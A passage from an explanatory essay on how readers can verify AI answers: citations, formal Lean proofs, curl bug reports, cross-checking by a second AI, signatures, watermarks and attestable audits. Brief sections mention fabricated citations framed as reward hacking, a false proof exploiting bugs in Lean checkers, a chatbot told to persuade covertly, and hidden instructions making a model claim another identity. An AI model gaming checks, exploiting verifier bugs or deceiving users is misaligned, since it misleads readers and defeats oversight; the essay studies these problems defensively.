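Source quality is harder to measure because people disagree about what makes a good source. Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) rated 1,517 references that nine chatbots gave in July 2025 on criteria such as authority and objectivity. ChatGPT and Claude averaged about 15.5 out of 20, while the Chinese model Hunyuan-TurboS averaged 11.7. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, about 18 percent of GPT-5.1's links went to the discussion site Reddit, compared with less than 1 percent for other models.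 Reddit is a poor source on drug doses, though it may be a good one on how people feel about a new phone.

Omissions also seem common. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports that deep research agents gave one-sided answers to 55 to 95 percent of questions about contested issues, depending on the agent. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers even when the researchers asked about the same debate from opposite sides. Two people with opposing views could each get a report full of real sources that support what they already think.

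### What citations do to trust

Citations can make people trust an answer more even if the links are irrelevant. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each in March 2024. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some got links from a web search about the answer, while others got random links from searches about other people's questions.

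Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and random citations raised it by about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance in a study of this size. Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one.

People checked citations for only about 10 percent of the answers that had them, and checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address. They trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, drawing on Baier's work to argue that people monitor someone less when they trust them.

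People who checked a random citation showed no detectable loss of trust in the chatbot's later answers. If that is typical, a system can cite irrelevant pages and lose little trust even when a user checks one.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence that bad links increase trust. Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults search results for nine questions on subjects such as inflation, vaccines and gun control, using answers from Google's AI search. Adding reference links to the AI answers increased trust by about the same amount whether or not the links were valid. People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, but this did not make them trust answers with bad links less. The effect of links was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, so it may depend heavily on the topic.

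By contrast, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that sources can help people reject wrong answers. They had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was sometimes wrong. When Theta gave an answer without an explanation, adding sources had these effects:

| Theta's answer | Agreement without sources | Agreement with sources |
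|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67% | 73% |
| Incorrect | 78% | 68% |

Discernment therefore rose from −11 to +5 percentage points. It started below zero because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong.

The links may explain the difference between these results. Theta's sources were mostly accurate and relevant even when its answer was wrong, so readers could use them to discover the error. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because it conflicted with its sources. Readers could not use the invalid links in Li and Aral's experiment this way.

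Even when given good sources, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, 37 percent of people who clicked gave the right answer, versus 24 percent of those who had sources but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Most of them still gave the wrong answer, even though the page they opened probably contained the right one.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar benefit when chatbots analyse data. The researchers linked each claim to the steps and results of the analysis behind it. Compared with no explanation, this made people rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate.

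### Why someone has to check

An AI system can make up a link with no effort, so citations can be a credible signal only if people check them and the developer loses something when they are bad.

Most people say they check AI answers at least sometimes. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 regular AI users in the United States in May 2025 for *When Should I Trust This?*, and only 39 said they never verified answers. But when Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of chatbot answers from nine systems, the highest click rate on references was only about 12 percent, for ChatGPT. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel a need to check the citations.

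Experts also miss bad citations. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from scientific papers. Some references couldn't be found even before chatbots became popular, so they measured how much the share of unfindable references had risen since then. They estimate that papers from 2025 in four large collections contain about 147,000 references to works that don't exist.

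About 79 percent of the nonexistent references in papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators, whose main job isn't checking references. When biology preprints with such references later appeared in journals, 85 percent of those references were still there. The authors, reviewers and editors could have caught each one by searching for its title.

Checking a few citations often fails to reveal a bad system. If 10 percent of a system's citations are bad and a reader checks five at random, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that all five are good.

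| Share of citations that are bad | Chance of finding one with 1 check | With 5 checks | With 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |

If 10 percent of citations are bad, a reader would need to check 29 to have a 95 percent chance of finding a bad one. In the Theta experiment, Kim and colleagues found that people who clicked on sources spent about a minute longer on each question. At a minute per citation, 29 checks would take about half an hour.

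Finding no bad citations should reassure her only slightly. Suppose 40 percent of systems are honest, as in the earlier pool, and 2 percent of an honest system's citations are bad, compared with 10 percent of a dishonest system's. If she checks five citations and all are good, the chance that her system is honest rises from 40 to just over 50 percent.

Those error rates are also optimistic. If honest systems left about half of their claims unsupported, as GPT-5.4 did in tests by Onweller and colleagues, almost every reader who checked five claims would find an unsupported one and learn very little about whether the system was honest. Developers of honest systems therefore need to make their citations much more reliable before a bad citation can count strongly against a dishonest competitor.

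The calculation also assumes that bad citations are scattered at random. A dishonest system could attach good citations to harmless statements and a misleading one to the statement that matters. So a reader with little time should first check the claim her decision depends on. For the importer, that means reading the official wording of the tariff exemption, even if she checks nothing else.

### Making checks cheaper

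Developers and outside researchers can reduce the work of checking in several ways, but none of them covers all four tests.

| Method | Does the page exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is it a good source? | Is contrary evidence missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted passage | Only if someone compares the quotation with the page | Usually clear, unless context is missing | Not shown | Not shown |
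| Link to the exact passage | Yes | Clear to a reader who opens it | The reader can see who published it | Not shown |
| Automatic check | Yes, for most pages | Often, but with errors | Rarely | Not from the citation alone |
| Published audit | Gives an average rate | Gives an average rate | Only if the auditors measure it | Only if the auditors measure it |

**Quoted passages.** A system can show, next to each claim, the exact source text it relies on. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, people preferred this to a bare link because it saved them work. The system could invent the quotation, but a simple program can check whether the words appear on the cited page.

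Quoting sources may also improve a system's citations. Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes that agents passed to each other with extracts from the sources, and told the agent writing the report not to use uncited information. Together, these changes raised citation recall by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7.

But an exact quotation can still mislead. In two of the systems, between 4 and 6 percent of extracts lacked necessary context. For example, "no serious side effects occurred" could come from a paragraph about patients who received a placebo.

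A link that opens the page at the relevant sentence lets the reader see what comes before and after it. It also shows who published the page, which a quotation might not. However, the reader still has to click, and the page may have changed or require a subscription. Linking to a dated copy would solve the problem of changed pages, if the publisher allowed it.

Software can already prevent most dead links. Rao and colleagues released a short program that tests web addresses and looks for missing pages in the Wayback Machine. When GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could use it to correct their answers, fewer than 1 percent of their links were confirmed dead. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, had access to the same program but kept suggesting addresses that the program had flagged.

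Fabricated addresses are hard to excuse when a free program can catch them. But dishonest developers can use the program too, so working links will become even weaker evidence of honesty as more developers adopt such tools.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is much harder to automate than checking whether the source exists. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that AI models still struggle to tell whether a legal source supports a claim, even when the source is known to be real. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic verification agreed with human reviewers on only 46 percent of sampled citations. It couldn't distinguish works that did not exist from works missing from its databases, or judge whether a real work supported the claim.

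Using several AI judges to check citations doesn't necessarily make the checks reliable. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that when judges disagree about how much support a claim needs from its source, a majority vote does not show which of them is right. AI judges can also make the same mistakes. To measure the judges' errors, researchers need citations that people have labelled.

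A published audit lets millions of readers benefit from checks by a few people. Someone who read the results from Onweller and colleagues could choose Claude Opus 4.5 over GPT-5 Mini without opening any links. But an audit measures one version of a system on one set of questions, and its average can hide large differences between subjects. Someone asking about a statin would need the figure for healthcare, where 17 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links did not work in the tests by Rao and colleagues, compared with 4 percent of its links on mathematics.

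Audits are also the most promising way to detect omissions, because auditors can look beyond the sources a system cited. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) proposes a way to estimate which conclusion the available documents support overall, even if an agent read an unrepresentative selection. The method uses records of how likely the agent was to choose each document. An auditor can then compare the estimate with the evidence behind the agent's report.

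The researchers tested the method on medical questions by ranking the documents in opposing orders, which changed what the agent read. Their estimate changed 39 percent less than a simple average of the documents read. Outside auditors would need the developer's search records to use this method, and a dishonest developer has good reason to withhold them.

Even with those records, the method can only compare a report with the available documents. If a drug company published its successful trials and withheld the others, a report that accurately reflected the published evidence would still make the company's pill look better than it is.

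## Answers that can be verified without trusting their source

If an AI system cites a page, readers have to trust whoever wrote the page instead of the system. Some answers require trust in neither, because they contain everything a reader needs to check them.

Suppose someone wants to know whether 8,633 is a prime number. By hand, she would have to try 24 primes, from 2 to 89, before finding one that divides it. If a chatbot tells her that 8,633 = 89 × 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly as the numbers get larger. A laptop can multiply two primes of several hundred digits each in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from their product.

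The chatbot's honesty doesn't matter here, because no developer can make the wrong factors multiply to 8,633. Even an imperfect check can make the source nearly irrelevant. Suppose a source is right only 10 percent of the time, and a check passes every right answer and one wrong answer in 1,000. The chance that an answer that passes is right is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.99

In the earlier pooling example, where the average system was right 68 percent of the time, the same check would raise that figure above 99.9 percent.

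However, verifying one statement this way does not show that the system that made it is reliable, so the system's next answer needs its own check.

It is also easier to prove that something exists than that it doesn't. If the chatbot says that 8,641 is prime, it has no factors to show, and the reader needs a more complicated proof. Similarly, a tenant can quickly check that her lease lets her leave early if the chatbot points to the clause. To check that there is no such clause, she has to read the whole lease.

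### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the points where this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

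On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. Readers had good reasons to doubt it. People claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Alpöge also worked for the company that sells Claude, and he published no paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of code.

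Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Formalising a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

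The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had already compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and several checking programs had accepted it.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, was one of the people who checked the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that two separate checking programs found no errors. He ran the checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but the verdicts came from the checking programs, not from Claude, and he published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks.

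On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that proves exactly the same statements in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein's final check of this version took five hours and used six checking programs, all of which accepted it.

Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they understood why. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide to the proof, with help from several AI systems, but it relies on 13 intermediate claims that it doesn't prove. The Lean code proves the whole result, so these gaps are only in the explanation.

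### What a reader still has to trust

Most people can't check a very long Lean proof themselves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean and mathematics, describes trying to compile Anthropic's 17-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic provided the machine the job needed, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most readers of such a proof have to trust the people who ran the checks. This is much easier to justify than trusting the proof's author, because the checkers work independently and any of them could report a failure.

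The checks also leave three other things to trust: the formal statement, the axioms and the checking program.

The formal statement has to mean the same thing as the conjecture. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but doesn't exclude zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone required n to be at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a very short proof even though the theorem covered no cases.

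A proof can also be valid but prove less than the reader expects. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 of those cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume the code proved the main theorem.

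The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of it 16 months before the proof appeared. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had examined it. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, so nobody could have altered the statement to fit the proof.

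An AI system's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated definitions.

A proof's *axioms* are the statements it assumes without proving. A Lean file can add its own axioms, so a dishonest author could assume the conclusion. Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Hales explains that mathematicians have shown how to translate a logic of the kind Lean uses into ordinary set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. Someone who rejected the proof because of its axioms would have to reject a great deal of other mathematics.

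The checking program can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The "disproof" exploited a bug in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks every proof. Lean's developers, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, released a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

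Mathematicians guard against such bugs by running several checkers that different people wrote. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that this is not foolproof. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Independent checkers rarely accept the same false proof by accident, but someone who studies both can construct one that they will accept.

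A better defence is a checker that has itself been proved never to accept a false proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building such a checker, which the community then used on the Riemann proof. Breitner also reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to. Still, developers now train AI systems to produce proofs that pass these checks, so the checkers have to withstand systems that would benefit from finding a bug.

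### Bug reports to curl

A computer can check part of a software bug report, but people have to judge the rest. The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, has billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has often written about the AI-generated reports that people send to the project.

Many AI-generated vulnerability reports in 2025 were worthless. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that described a flaw in a function that didn't exist. The report included an invented debugging session and crash, which looked like evidence, but a written account of a crash doesn't prove that the crash happened. A useful report includes a *reproducer*, a file or short program that makes the crash happen on the maintainers' own computers.

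Worthless reports took much less work to produce than to reject. In September 2025 the curl project had a security team of seven and was receiving three or four reports a week. According to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, assessing one took from hours to several days and usually involved several people. People suggested charging a fee and refunding it for proper reports, which would have worked like the bond described earlier, but Stenberg thought this too hostile for an open project. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

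The curl maintainers had plenty of reason to distrust all AI output, but they still checked it. By October 2025 they had worked through 809 potential problems found by two AI tools. About 15 percent were real, and the maintainers fixed them (Stenberg, 2025, *Daniel's week*, October 17). Aisle, the company behind one of the tools, has since found 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, also credits the skilled people who worked with the company's AI.

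The worthless reports then almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026) says in *High-Quality Chaos* that nearly every report in April 2026 involved AI, but that 15 to 16 percent described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as many as before AI reports became common. Better AI tools probably explain much of this. Ending the rewards may also have discouraged people who only wanted money.

Some people still urged Stenberg to ignore anything that AI had helped to find. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replies that this would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws. Stenberg adds that AI reports now often include good reproducers, which used to take people a lot of work.

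A batch of reports from November shows how much a reproducer can settle. Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, with reproducers. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| A real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

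Therefore, 91 percent of the reports were right that curl had a problem, but only 11 percent were right that the problem was a vulnerability. A reproducer can show that the program misbehaves, but people still have to judge whether an attacker could realistically exploit it. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the 11 percent figure. The report that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

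Even accurate reports can overwhelm the people who check them. In October 2026, the curl project began asking people to submit minor vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes the main maintainers as overloaded and sees no end to the reports. If an honest AI system sends more correct answers than people have time to check, some important ones may go unread.

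### Where no proof exists

Most questions in history, medicine and politics have no answer that a computer could prove. Lean could verify a calculation of how much simvastatin builds up in the blood when an antibiotic slows its clearance. But the calculation depends on how much the antibiotic slows clearance, which is measured in patients. If that figure were wrong, a valid proof would still give the wrong answer.

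An honest system can separate the parts of an answer that readers can check from the parts they can't. Suppose a chatbot says that a city's rent cap reduced the number of homes for rent by 8 percent. It could provide the public data and a short program that reproduces the figure. Readers could then confirm the arithmetic and see which years and neighbourhoods the chatbot included. They would still have to judge whether those choices were sensible and whether the cap caused the fall.

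Citations make some claims easy to check but leave others to judgment. When a chatbot answers a question about the history of a war, it can link to a scan of a telegram to show that a minister sent it, but readers must still judge who was to blame for the war. A cryptographic signature would help even less, since it could show which system wrote the answer but not whether the answer was true.

Partial checks can still discourage lying if being caught is costly. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, model a source that makes specific claims, some of which the receiver checks at random. Suppose the source gains 10 if a lie succeeds and loses 40 if the receiver catches it, and that lying takes no more effort than telling the truth. If the chance of being caught is p, lying doesn't pay when

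p × (10 + 40) ≥ 10

The receiver therefore needs to catch only one lie in five.

Bańka and Chudziak also ran a simulation in which an AI trader proposed deals to an AI risk manager. When the trader could attach checkable claims, the risk manager approved many more deals that were borderline but acceptable, and it still approved few bad ones. Some of this improvement was built in, because the risk manager's rules required it to reject borderline deals that came without such claims. The simulation also supplied the true facts for the audits, which an auditor of claims about a rent cap would not have.

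### Asking a second AI

Someone who can't check an answer herself might ask another AI system to check it. This works well if the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about 10 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong about only 1 percent, so an answer they agree on is very likely to be right. The benefit shrinks as they share more errors:

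| Share of the first system's errors that the second repeats | How often they agree | How often an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 82% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 96% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

Two AI systems agree most often when they make the same errors, which is also when their agreement is the weakest evidence that an answer is correct. If the second system repeats every error the first makes, the reader learns nothing from their agreement, although she may feel much more confident.

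Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg found that AI systems share many errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' answers were after allowing for accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree because both are right. It found that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. Newer models may differ, but they are still trained on much of the same text, so a misconception that is common online could easily lead several of them to the same wrong answer.

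A dishonest developer that knows which AI its customers use as a checker could make the problem worse on purpose. It could test every answer with that checker and release only the ones that pass, including false ones. Those answers would then pass the customers' own checks, however accurate the checker was on ordinary answers.

Using checkers from different companies helps only if their errors differ. Varying what they rely on is probably more useful. If one system answers a question about a drug from memory, another reads the drug's official label, and a pharmacist looks at the patient's records, a mistake in one is less likely to appear in the others.

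A second AI can also be more helpful if it gives its evidence as well as a verdict. If the woman with the statin asks another chatbot whether the warning is right, a "yes" may only repeat an error that both systems learned from the same websites. If the chatbot shows her the passage in the simvastatin label that lists clarithromycin among the drugs to avoid, she can check the warning against it herself.

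## What cryptographic attestation proves and what it leaves open

Suppose a chatbot writes, "You cannot take clarithromycin with simvastatin." Someone takes a screenshot, deletes the "not", and posts it online. Readers who know the combination is dangerous will blame the chatbot.

An *attestation* is a cryptographically signed statement about where an output came from or what produced it. It can help readers tell what a system really wrote, but unlike a proof or a reproducer, it doesn't let them check the answer's content.

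### How a digital signature works

The company that runs the chatbot creates two linked keys, which are just large numbers. It keeps the *private key* secret and publishes the *public key*. Signing and checking an answer then takes four steps:

1. The company's software puts the answer through a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a short number called a hash. Changing even one letter almost always changes the hash.
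2. The software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.
3. The company sends the reader the answer and the signature.
4. The reader's software hashes the answer it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature fits that hash.

RSA, a widely used signature scheme, can be shown with tiny numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the chatbot's answer has the hash 4. To sign it, the company raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

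4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16

The signature is 16. To check it, the reader's software raises 16 to the 3rd power and does the same:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4

The result is 4, which matches the hash. If the altered answer has the hash 9, the signature no longer matches. To forge a new one, the person who altered the answer would need the private key. With numbers this small, she could work it out by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which are far too large to factor this way.

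A screenshot is harder to deal with because it contains no signature to check. The company can publish the signed original, but that doesn't prove the chatbot never gave the other answer to someone else. Signatures would help more if the company signed every answer and readers knew it. Readers could then ask whoever posted the screenshot for the signed text, and be suspicious if that person couldn't provide it.

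Readers also need to know that the public key belongs to the company. They usually rely on a *certificate*, a signed statement from another organisation that the key is the company's.

Attestations can support several different claims about an AI answer, and each requires the reader to trust someone:

| Claim | Mechanism | Whom the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| This company issued this text or file | Digital signature | The company to protect its key, and the organisation that certified the key |
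| AI produced this | Watermark | The developer that holds the watermark's key and runs the detector |
| This model gave this answer to this question | Secure hardware | The hardware's maker |
| This model gave this answer to this question | Zero-knowledge proof | The people who designed and wrote the proof software |
| This model got this score on this test | Attestable audit | The hardware's maker and the test's author |

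### Who issued a file

The main standard for signing media is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A signer attaches a *manifest*, a signed record of the file's creation and edits, which the coalition calls Content Credentials. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, the coalition had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but adoption was uneven.

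*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how software checks a manifest. The software verifies the signature, looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted signers, and compares the file's hash with the one in the manifest. If the file has changed since signing, the hashes won't match.

C2PA is of limited use for chatbot answers. It covers text only in files, such as PDFs and Office documents, that can hold its provenance record (the manifest). Copying an answer from a signed PDF into an email does not copy the manifest.

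The manifest can also be wrong. A valid signature shows that the signer made the manifest's statements, but the signer could have claimed that a picture came from a camera when it came from an image generator. Young and colleagues point out that how much to trust the content depends on how much one trusts the signer.

### Whether AI was involved

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive copying. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) describes how one can work in text. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next *token*, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Often several choices work equally well, such as "strong" or "solid". A secret key, combined with the preceding text, determines which ones the model should favour. A detector with the same key counts how many favoured tokens appear.

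In Every's illustration, 7 of 8 interchangeable words match the key in a watermarked passage, compared with 4 of 8 in an ordinary one. If each word has a 50 percent chance of matching by luck, an ordinary passage will have 7 or more matches about 3.5 percent of the time, which is too often to justify accusing anyone of using AI. In an ordinary text with 100 such words, the chance of 70 or more matches is only about 1 in 25,000.

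Short answers are therefore hard to mark. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the drafters of an EU code on marking AI content set a length threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, after discussions with major developers. The chatbot's one-sentence warning about simvastatin is far shorter than that.

Google DeepMind has used a system called SynthID to watermark text from its Gemini models since 2024. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that Anthropic based Claude's watermark on the published text version of SynthID, and that Google and OpenAI use SynthID for images.

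Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that heavy rewriting can make Claude's watermark undetectable, and that the watermark may appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated. Detecting the watermark therefore shows at most that Claude was probably involved, not that it came up with the claims.

Claude's mark also doesn't identify the person, organisation or conversation behind a text. If a drug company and a hospital both built assistants on Claude, text from both would carry the same kind of mark. A reader could learn that a text probably came through Claude but not which assistant wrote it, so she couldn't use the mark to tell an honest assistant from a dishonest one.

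### Which model answered

A company's signature doesn't show which model the company used. Many businesses sell access to models that others developed, and a large model costs more to run than a small one. A seller can save money by advertising one model and using another, which researchers call *model substitution*.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how well outsiders could detect this. The seller in their tests often used a *quantized* model, a version that stores its numbers less precisely to save memory and computing. Most of the tests that rely only on a model's answers worked badly:

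- **Recognising its style.** Earlier research had trained software to tell different models' writing apart with about 98 percent accuracy. Cai and colleagues found that such software could tell a model from its quantized version only about half the time, no better than guessing.
- **Asking what it is.** Models usually gave their general name but rarely their exact size or version. A hidden instruction to claim another identity often worked.
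- **Giving it an exam.** One version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 78.2 percent on a general-knowledge test and its quantized version 77.8 percent. A dishonest seller could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the real model.
- **Comparing many answers statistically.** This sometimes worked when every answer came from the quantized model. When only 20 percent did, the test raised the alarm about as often as it would have for an honest seller.

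A stronger method compares the probabilities the model assigned to each token with those from a trusted copy. But sellers often don't reveal these probabilities, and the tester needs her own copy of the model.

The substitutions hardest to detect also changed exam scores the least, so a user might not lose much by getting a quantized model. A model retrained to favour a sponsor would be more worrying, because it could score nearly the same and still give slanted advice about that sponsor's products.

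Cai and colleagues show that sellers have a motive to substitute models and could hide it, but they didn't measure how often it happens. Newer research looks at *relays*, services that pass customers' questions to models run by others. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds a reference fingerprint for each of 16 models to test whether a relay is using the model it names. It also estimates what share of answers comes from a different model when a relay mixes models.

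Secure hardware can provide more direct evidence. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. In *remote attestation*, the hardware signs a statement containing hashes of what is running inside, using a key that cannot leave the chip. A user's software can compare the model's hash with the one published for the advertised model. If the seller has loaded a different model, the hashes won't match.

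This protection can have little effect on a model's speed. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. Protection reduced the speed by about 3 percent, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, with 64 requests at once, and by 15 percent with one request at a time. They consider adoption the main obstacle, because sellers have to install the hardware and agree to provide attestations.

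Users then have to trust the hardware's maker instead of the seller. Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware, and makers have to withdraw trust from versions with known weaknesses.

A *zero-knowledge proof of inference* requires no special hardware. The seller publishes a *commitment*, a number that fixes the model's contents without revealing them. With each answer, the seller supplies a mathematical proof that running that model on the user's question produced the answer. The user's software can check the proof without seeing the model, much as Lean can check a proof without anyone having to trust the proof's author.

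But these proofs take a lot of computing to produce. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes them as orders of magnitude slower than secure hardware. If a proof made an answer even 100 times as expensive, a one-cent answer would cost a dollar. That might be acceptable for a court case or a large loan, but not for everyday questions.

With either method, a genuine model may still be following hidden instructions. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was instructed to persuade people and conceal that it was doing so. An attestation that covered only the model would have been valid for that chatbot. To be useful to someone worried about slanted answers, the attestation would also have to cover the instructions and let her, or an auditor she trusts, read them.

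### Which test the model passed

Someone who knows which model she is using may still want evidence that it performs well. An audit could provide this, but developers don't want to hand over their models, and auditors don't want developers to see the test questions and train for them.

Schnabl and colleagues built a system that lets both sides keep their secrets:

1. The developer sends its encrypted model to a trusted execution environment, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
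2. The environment runs the test, then signs a statement that links the model's hash, the test's hash and the score.
3. The system publishes this statement in a public log.
4. When a user later asks a question, another secure environment checks that it is running the model with that hash. It returns the answer with a signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the score.

The user can confirm that her answer came from the audited model. Without this check, a developer could submit one model for the audit and give customers a worse one.

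The prototype ran a small Llama model on Amazon's secure hardware, which had no GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs AI models. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without the protection and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. The prototype was therefore about 48 times as expensive as a normal setup. The protection roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU multiplied it by about 22.

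Schnabl and colleagues expect that the overhead could fall to about 5x with GPUs that support secure environments. That estimate may be too high, since Cai and colleagues found only a 3 percent loss of speed on such a GPU. Very large models were harder to handle in 2025 because the secure environments Schnabl and colleagues considered could not combine several GPUs.

The prototype also had to use a quantized model, which did somewhat worse than the full model on general-knowledge questions and summaries. The system can prove that a quantized model came from a particular full model, so a developer could audit the quantized model and sell access to the full one. But this doesn't prove that the two behave alike, so a user of the full model would have to treat the audit score as an estimate.

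The score is also only as informative as the test. To catch the drug company's assistant, someone would have to write a test that includes questions about cheaper alternatives and deducts points for leaving out the generic.

### A false answer with valid attestations

Suppose the woman with the statin asks a different chatbot about clarithromycin, and it replies with a page assuring her that the combination is safe. The answer has a valid signature from the company that runs the chatbot, and a detector finds a watermark in it. Secure hardware attests that the advertised model wrote the answer, and an attestable audit shows that this model scored 95 percent on a test about drug interactions.

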